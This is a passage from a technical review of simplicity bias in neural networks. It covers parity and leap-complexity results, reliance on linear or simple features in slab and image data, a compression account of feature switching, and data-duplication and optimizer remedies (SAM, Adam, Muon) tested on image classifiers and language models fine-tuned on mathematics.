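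| Target | Leap complexity | Predicted steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |

The first target contains the fourth target as its last term, yet it should take far fewer steps to learn, because the network can find x₁ from the linear term and each further term then adds only one coordinate. An early linear phase can speed up nonlinear learning in this way as long as the linear and nonlinear parts share coordinates. Kernel methods, including networks in the lazy regime, don't benefit from this structure and need on the order of d⁴ examples for both targets.

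Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 300 neurons on a target whose four terms added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The test error fell in steps as the network learned one term after another, and the long plateaus between steps had roughly the predicted lengths.

The conjecture excludes certain exceptional combinations of coefficients, and the proof is much narrower than the conjecture. The proof covers only two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and targets of a special form. The networks are trained one layer at a time by SGD, with a projection step that keeps the weights bounded. The proof is also for individual SGD steps instead of gradient flow, because the standard continuous approximation for wide networks stops being accurate after about d steps. The delay comes largely from noise in single examples, which gradient flow on a fixed dataset doesn't have.

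### Parities in MLPs and transformers

*Sometimes less is more* compares a transformer with an MLP (multilayer perceptron, an ordinary fully connected network) on parities of up to about 22 bits, where only half of the bits determine the label. The leap formula doesn't give step counts for these tasks, because it assumes the number of relevant coordinates stays fixed as d grows.

With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 steps, both networks reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. At 16 bits, they generalized from about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the MLP reached 22 bits, but the transformer did worse than before. When the transformer received fresh examples at every step, it failed on parities of more than 10 bits.

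The table gives the transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit parity, first with 10,000 steps for every training set and then with 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | 1.25 steps per example: training | 1.25 steps per example: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
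| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the training set without learning the rule. With 80,000 examples, it had learned nothing after 10,000 steps but was perfect after 100,000. At 8,000 examples, the two budgets are identical, so the gap of about 5 points in test accuracy gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

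Longer training didn't remove the slowdown entirely. On a 22-bit parity, the transformer fitted 90.4% of 24,000 training examples after 30,000 steps, but only 77.1% of 240,000 examples after 300,000 steps. Test accuracy was still higher with the larger set (70.2% versus 59.7%).

When some of the labels were wrong, which architecture did better depended on the task. The transformer was less sensitive to noise, while the MLP often memorized the wrong labels. The MLP did better on long parities, especially when it had many examples. These differences can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP at the same width setting, and was trained with a different learning rate and stronger regularization. All the experiments used Adam or AdamW, so they don't show how plain SGD would behave.

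### Telling a delay from a permanent failure

A flat loss curve can mean that training is slow or that it is stuck. During a parity plateau, neurons still point in many directions and the gradient is small but not zero, so the network can eventually learn the relevant coordinates. In the three-point example, the gradient vanishes at the endpoint, and no active neuron remains in the directions that would lower the loss. One could therefore tell the two cases apart by checking where the neurons point and which directions would reduce the remaining errors, without waiting for the loss to change.

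Training for longer is a less conclusive test. Boursier and Flammarion continued one of their runs with 8,000 examples for another 4 million steps while gradually reducing the learning rate. The training loss barely changed, falling from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815. This is evidence against the explanation that large steps had kept the network from settling at an exact fit. But the learning rate shrank so quickly that the extra steps added only about 4% to the original training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes, so a very slow escape would not have shown up.

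It is still unclear what gradient flow does in GELU networks when no linear classifier fits the data. Theory predicts that infinitely wide networks with a smooth activation eventually interpolate the data, but GELU networks with 10,000 neurons did not, even with 500 examples. They may have been too narrow or trained too briefly.

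## Does reliance on a linear feature do harm, and can other data or optimizers reduce it?

When no linear classifier fits the data, a high training loss can show that the network has missed something. With linearly separable data, the loss doesn't show this, because a network can reach perfect accuracy with one linear feature and ignore others that predict the label just as well. This is harmless while the linear feature stays reliable, but not if the feature changes in new inputs or was less accurate than the others to begin with.

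### One linear feature among many nonlinear ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. A feature is a coordinate, or a block of pixels, that predicts the label on its own. In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1, and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the classes occupy five alternating intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds. The main dataset has one linear feature and 49 independent 5-slab features, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. A random rotation of the data spreads every feature over many input entries.

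A second dataset pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment. In one class, a 0 appears with a car, and in the other, a 1 appears with a truck. The digit is the simple feature, but a GoogLeNet network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

To test which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomized one feature, or one group of features, at a time by replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. This breaks the link between the feature and the label but leaves the feature's overall distribution unchanged. They then measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is 1 if every positive example gets a higher output than every negative one, and about 0.5 if the outputs are unrelated to the labels.

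Randomizing the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, while randomizing all 49 slabs together left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the sizes of the outputs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. Even with 249 slabs, a network with 2,000 neurons still did not use them. On the images, four large convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit.

When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so the networks that relied on that feature could have learned the slabs instead. On another dataset, with one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs, networks relied on the 5-slab. So networks rely on the simplest feature available, whether or not it is linear.

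Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a two-layer ReLU network. The data have one linear coordinate with values −1 and 1, one 3-slab coordinate with values −1, 0 and 1, and noise in the remaining d − 2 coordinates. After a constant number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the slab coordinate by a factor of order √d log d, which is about 900 for d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

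The calculation behind early alignment explains why the network learns the linear coordinate first. In the slab coordinate, one class has the value 0 and the other has −1 or 1. If −1 and 1 are equally common, the label-weighted average of the slab coordinate is zero, so the first gradient points along the linear coordinate.

The theorem's hinge loss then helps keep the network from learning the slab. This loss is max(0, 1 − q), where q is the network's output, counted as positive when it is on the correct side. The loss reaches zero when q is 1. At the point in training that the theorem describes, the linear coordinate alone brings q to just under 1, so almost no error remains for the slab to correct. With logistic loss, the weights would keep growing, and the theorem doesn't cover what would happen then.

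### Costs in robustness and accuracy

In the 50-feature data, every example lies within distance 1 of the linear boundary, and the closest lie only 0.1 away. If a classifier averaged one vote from each feature, examples could lie at a distance of order √d from its boundary, because an attacker would have to change many features to reverse the result. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small perturbation that would fool a network on many inputs. The linear feature accounted for 99.6% of the size of the perturbation they found. Different architectures had nearly the same weakness, so an attack on one also worked on the others.

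A network that ignores most features also gives misleading confidence. If the linear feature indicates one class and all 49 slabs indicate the other, the network is as confident as if they agreed.

Relying on a linear feature can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy by giving 10% of the examples values between −0.1 and 0.1 that were unrelated to the label. Half of these examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary, so the linear feature alone allows at most 95% accuracy. The other features were 7-slabs, which still allowed 100%. Six fully connected networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, although networks of the same sizes reached 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't close the gap.

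Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the examples that the linear feature misclassifies. They apparently memorized these examples, since learning the slabs would also have raised test accuracy. A network can therefore fit the last training examples without learning the better feature.

Shah and colleagues tried two common remedies. Averaging several independently trained networks helped a little, but the average still used none of the slabs, because each network had learned the same feature. Adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, increased the margin somewhat when there were several simple features to combine, but it didn't make the networks use the complex ones.

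### Dependence on a few directions

Randomizing a feature requires knowing in advance what the features are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, removed this requirement by defining the bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input. Let P be the projection onto a few directions and P⊥ the projection onto all the others. A network f has the bias if

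f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x)

for typical inputs x and x′, and if a second network trained only on P⊥x is also accurate. The first condition means that the output hardly changes when the rest of the input comes from another example. The second ensures that the network has ignored something useful.

Morwani and colleagues proved that infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks have this bias on a broad class of data. In this class, the coordinates are independent given the label, and exactly one is linearly separable, with a margin γ of at least 1. If gradient flow outside the lazy regime converges and some technical conditions hold, the network becomes equivalent to two neurons that use only the linearly separable coordinate and a bias term.

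The proof relies on Chizat and Bach's result that such networks reach the largest normalized margin. The network therefore ignores the other coordinates even though it maximizes the margin, the reverse of what happens on Lyu and colleagues' hinted data. This happens because normalized margin and distance from the boundary can favour different classifiers.

For example, suppose there are 50 coordinates. Positive examples have 1 in the first and ±1 in each of the others, while negative examples have −1 in the first and 0 in the others. The boundary x₁ = 0 is at distance 1 from every example. Examples from opposite classes are √53, or about 7.3, apart, so the boundary of a nearest-neighbor classifier would be about 3.6 from every example. But a neuron tuned to one pattern of ±1 entries responds weakly to most of the 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, and a network that uses many such neurons needs larger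 weights. On these data, no two-layer ReLU network has a larger normalized margin than one that uses only the first coordinate, if bias terms count as weights.

Morwani and colleagues looked for the bias in real data by training a two-layer network with 100 neurons on the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet computes for each image. They kept the ResNet-50's weights fixed and chose P from the main directions in the new network's first-layer weights. The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after swapping part of the input with another example. In the last column, the correct label comes from the example that supplies everything outside P. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds shows waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds that usually match the bird.

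| Dataset | Directions in P | Original accuracy | All other directions swapped | Directions in P swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| Digit and photograph | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 |

On two-class Imagenette, one direction out of 2,048 thus accounts for nearly all of the network's accuracy. The dependence is still less extreme than on the slab data. Swapping the other directions lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points and changes the outputs by 25% to 39% of their size. The two Waterbirds classes differ in size, so random predictions are right more than half the time, which makes the 62.5% less surprising.

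The definition also suggests a remedy. Morwani and colleagues trained a second network on P⊥x, which forced it to use other directions, and averaged its outputs with those of the first. On two-class Imagenette, two independently trained networks shared about 96% of their mistakes, measured against the smaller set of mistakes, while the first network and its forced partner shared about 79%. The combined pair was also much more robust to random noise added to the pretrained features. Shah and colleagues' ordinary ensembles lacked this advantage because their members were not forced to use different directions.

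### When the simple feature is the right one

The same preference protects a network when the complex feature is the unreliable one. For instance, in Boursier and Flammarion's noisy regression problem, the network predicted new data better because it stayed close to a linear function. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to predict which of two features a network will use, given the amount of training data.

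Their account treats learning as compression. To transmit the labels of N examples to somebody who already has the inputs, one can send a model and then correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

L(p) + N × (average cost per label),

where L(p) is the length of the description of model p. A simple model is cheap to describe, but if it predicts poorly, it costs more for every label. The complex model becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds the difference in description length divided by the difference in cost per label.

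Suppose a shortcut is 90% accurate and a more complex rule is 99% accurate. If their probabilities are well calibrated, the shortcut needs 0.47 bits to encode each label and the complex rule needs 0.08. If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the switch to the complex rule comes at about 2,600 examples. If the shortcut is only 75% accurate, the switch comes at about 1,400, because a less accurate shortcut needs more bits per label.

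This calculation gives a plausible explanation of both results on the data of Shah and colleagues. When every feature is perfect, switching to the slabs saves no bits per label, so no amount of data would justify it. Relying on the noisy linear feature adds an average of 0.1 bits per label, because one example in ten is a coin toss. A network would then need ten examples for every extra bit it takes to describe the slabs. If the slabs took 5,000 extra bits, the switch would come at 50,000 examples, even if 10,000 were enough to learn the slabs in isolation. Training on many more examples of the same noisy data would test this explanation.

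### Two thresholds for the amount of data

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, so the digit's shape was the reliable feature. Its colour was a simple shortcut that correlated with the label in the training data. Every image also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of patterns that depended on the image's source. A network could use the watermarks to predict the training labels very well, but only by memorizing many patterns, which would be useless for images from a new source.

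Marty and colleagues varied how well each feature predicted the label. More data helped when colour was the main rival to shape, because networks relied on colour at first and then on shape. But when the watermarks were the main rival, more data eventually hurt, as reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then gave way to reliance on the watermarks. So there can be two thresholds for the amount of data. Above the lower one, the network stops relying on the shortcut, and above the upper one, it starts relying on a complex feature that is unreliable. Between the two, simplicity bias helps the network reach the right answer.

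Across Marty and colleagues' experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only models that use one feature at a time, but the networks changed gradually. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Another caveat is that they measured each feature's description length by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative, and adding up the excess loss before the network had learned it. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The high correlation shows that learning curves for the separate features predict which one a network relies on when both are present. It doesn't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another, a question that the theories of early training address.

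### Duplicating the examples that networks learn late

The three points that Lyu and colleagues added leave the bias in place and change only the margin it leads to. Other changes to the data are meant to weaken the bias. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, USEFUL ("UpSample Early For Uniform Learning"), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*.

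USEFUL begins with a short training run that ends about when the training error stops falling quickly. A clustering algorithm then splits the examples in each class into two groups according to the network's outputs. The group with the lower average loss should contain most of the examples with an easily learned feature. USEFUL adds one extra copy of every example in the other group and restarts training from the original weights. In CIFAR-10, the duplicated images tended to show small or partly hidden objects, while the rest showed the whole object clearly.

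Nguyen and colleagues cluster the outputs because the loss on a single example fluctuates during training, which makes a good cut-off hard to choose. Misclassification is also a poor guide, since early in training a network may still misclassify examples that have the easy feature.

USEFUL lowered the test error of residual networks on all five image datasets tested, with both SGD and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM is an optimizer designed to find solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. On STL10, SGD with USEFUL did better than SAM alone. USEFUL duplicated about 30% of the examples in CIFAR-10 and 60% in Tiny-ImageNet, with the other datasets in between, so training took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long, while SAM doubles the training time. Duplicating random examples worked considerably worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the gain doesn't come from longer training.

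These tests used new images from the same distribution, where every feature is as reliable as in training. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Waterbirds, where the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and measured accuracy on a balanced test set. USEFUL improved accuracy by 5.8% and SAM by 6.21%. This is better evidence of less reliance on a shortcut, since the background doesn't help identify the bird in balanced data.

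The theory behind USEFUL supports the method only loosely. It covers strengthening a slowly learned feature within each example, whereas USEFUL makes some examples more frequent. In the paper's artificial data, every example contains the slow feature and 90% also contain a fast one. Duplicating the other 10% lowers the share with the fast feature to 82%, which slows that feature's early growth by only 9%. The copies probably matter more later, when the network already fits the examples with the fast feature and most of the remaining loss comes from the examples without it.

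### A version for language models

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to fine-tuning language models on mathematics. They trained a small model, Pythia-70M, for a third of a pass through about 262,000 problems with solutions, and recorded its loss on each problem at five points. They clustered these loss curves into two groups and duplicated the harder group, about 38% of the data. Then they fine-tuned larger models on the enlarged dataset for three passes with the AdamW optimizer. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

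| Model | Original data | Hard examples duplicated | Random examples duplicated | Easy examples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 26.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3 | 20.5 | – | – |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The gains are between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points. The figure of up to 18% in the paper's abstract is the relative improvement for Gemma3, the weakest model. In the two models with controls, duplicating random examples changed little and duplicating easy ones lowered accuracy, so the effect depends on which examples are duplicated.

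However, accuracy fell on some benchmarks. Phi-2 dropped from 60.2% to 58.0% on the DeepMind problems, and Llama3.2 lost about 1.5 points on each of two others. Gangavarapu and colleagues also selected each model's final checkpoint by its average accuracy on these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates all the scores. In a set of repeated runs, Phi-2 averaged 57.3% with examples selected using Pythia, which would halve its gain, and 58.0% with examples selected using Phi-2 itself.

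### SAM compared with gradient descent

SAM changes the training step instead of the data. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed why it might also weaken simplicity bias, using a small convolutional network with the activation z³. When an average neuron's alignment with a feature is g, gradient descent increases it at a rate proportional to

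(share of examples with the feature) × (strength)³ × g².

In one of their experiments, the fast feature had strength 1 and occurred in 90% of the examples, while the slow feature had strength 0.2 and occurred in all of them. At equal alignment, the fast feature therefore grows about 112 times as fast as the slow one (0.9/0.008).

SAM's uphill step lowers a neuron's alignment, g, with each feature, and it lowers alignment with the fast feature most because the gradient is largest there. Suppose the step reduces alignment with the fast feature by 20% and barely changes alignment with the slow one. Since growth depends on g², the update to the fast feature shrinks by 36%, but the update to the slow feature stays almost the same.

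Nguyen and colleagues proved that, early in training, the gap between the two alignments is smaller at every step under SAM than under gradient descent. This is weak evidence that SAM learns the features more evenly, because SAM learns both more slowly, and any slower learner would have a smaller gap at the same step. The theory's more convincing result is that, from the same weights, the slow feature makes up a larger share of SAM's update than of gradient descent's. In the experiment, gradient descent learned the fast feature after about 250 steps and SAM after about 450. From about step 500, SAM was ahead on the slow feature but still behind on the fast one.

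Gangavarapu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a simplified transformer that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. It learns the main directions of variation in the data one after another, in order of their strength λ. Early in learning a direction, its weight v follows

dv/dt = λ²v² under gradient flow, and dv/dt = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v under SAM,

up to a common time scale, where ρ is the size of the uphill step. The extra term slows every direction, although the paper's introduction describes SAM as speeding up the more complex ones. The theorem is about relative times, which become more even.

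SAM's effect can be small. In an example with two directions of strengths 8 and 1, both weights start at 0.01, and 2ρ/√3 is 0.005. The early phase ends at weights of 0.02 and 0.04, because the theory makes these final values proportional to λ^(−1/3). The weaker direction then takes 96 times as long as the stronger one under gradient flow and 88 times as long under SAM. SAM also takes more memory and training time for large language models. A variant that Gangavarapu and colleagues tried on Phi-2 needed about twice the memory and six times the training time of AdamW.

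In both theories, a "simple" feature is a strong or frequent one. The fast and slow features are both single directions, so neither needs a more complicated boundary than the other. These results therefore concern how quickly a network learns features of different strength, which overlaps only partly with the preference for linear over nonlinear functions.

### Adam and Muon

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Gradient descent moves a weight with a gradient of 0.9 about 112 times as far as one with a gradient of 0.008, but an idealized form of Adam moves every weight by the same amount. A weak feature can therefore catch up with a strong one, at least if it has weights of its own.

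Adam can reduce the bias toward simple features, but it doesn't remove it in general. In *The Rich and the Simple*, networks trained with Adam avoided the linear boundary that gradient descent learned on the Gaussian clusters. But Shah and colleagues found extreme reliance on the simplest feature with several optimizers. Belrose and colleagues also saw networks learn simple statistics first, and most of those networks were trained with AdamW. This may be because Adam rescales individual weights, whereas a feature may be spread over many of them, as in the rotated slab data.

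Muon avoids this dependence on individual weights by treating each weight matrix as a whole. A gradient matrix is a sum of components, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Muon sets all these strengths to roughly 1, so weak components grow as fast as strong ones.

A two-layer linear network shows the effect. Suppose the target has two components with strengths 10 and 1, and each layer starts with a weight of 0.001 on both, already pointing the right way. Under gradient flow, the network is halfway to the strong component after 0.8 units of time and halfway to the weak one after 6.9. Under idealized Muon, the weights on both components grow by 1 per unit of time. The weak component needs smaller weights, so the network learns it first, getting halfway after 0.7 units, compared with 2.2 for the strong one.

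This helps if the weak component is a useful feature that gradient descent would learn too late, but does harm if it is noise. Stopping gradient flow once it has learned 90% of the strong component would leave out almost all of the noise, but idealized Muon has fitted the noise completely by then. Early stopping, a common protection against overfitting, depends on the order of learning that Muon removes. There may be a similar risk with Marty and colleagues' watermarks, which a learner with less preference for simple features might adopt with less data.

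The measured differences in language models are small. When Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, its average accuracy was 56.5% with AdamW and 57.2% with Muon. Duplicating the hard examples still helped with Muon, raising the average to 58.0%. Muon did better than AdamW on one set of word problems (64.9% against 60.7%) but worse on the DeepMind problems (57.5% against 60.2%). These averages can't show whether a weaker simplicity bias caused either difference.

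### From toy data to large models

Networks trained on the slab data ignore useful features completely, but this depends on unusual conditions. The simple feature predicts the label perfectly or nearly so, the features are independent once the label is known, and the complex ones give no gradient early in training. Real features are usually imperfect and overlap, so a network can predict better by combining them. The milder dependence that Morwani and colleagues measured on real images is probably a better guide to practice.

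In their experiment, "linear" also means linear in the features of a pretrained model, which the network received as input. A single direction among those features can correspond to a complicated property of the image, such as the presence of a certain animal, so a classifier that is linear in them can be highly nonlinear in the pixels. Marty and colleagues make the related point that pretraining already accounts for part of the description length of complex features, so a fine-tuned model may adopt them with much less data than a network trained from scratch.

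For large language models, the evidence is still indirect. The models that Gangavarapu and colleagues tested had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and fine-tuning changed only small added sets of weights. Training on hard problems improved average accuracy, but the results don't show which features the models used before or after fine-tuning. Harder problems may simply teach the models more mathematics.

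A version of the randomization test could separate these explanations. Researchers would choose a shortcut that works on most training problems, such as a phrase that usually signals subtraction, and write test problems that contain the phrase but require a different operation. If duplicating hard examples reduces simplicity bias, accuracy should rise more on these problems than on equally difficult ones where the shortcut works. Repeating the comparison with AdamW, SAM and Muon would show whether changing the optimizer has the same effect.
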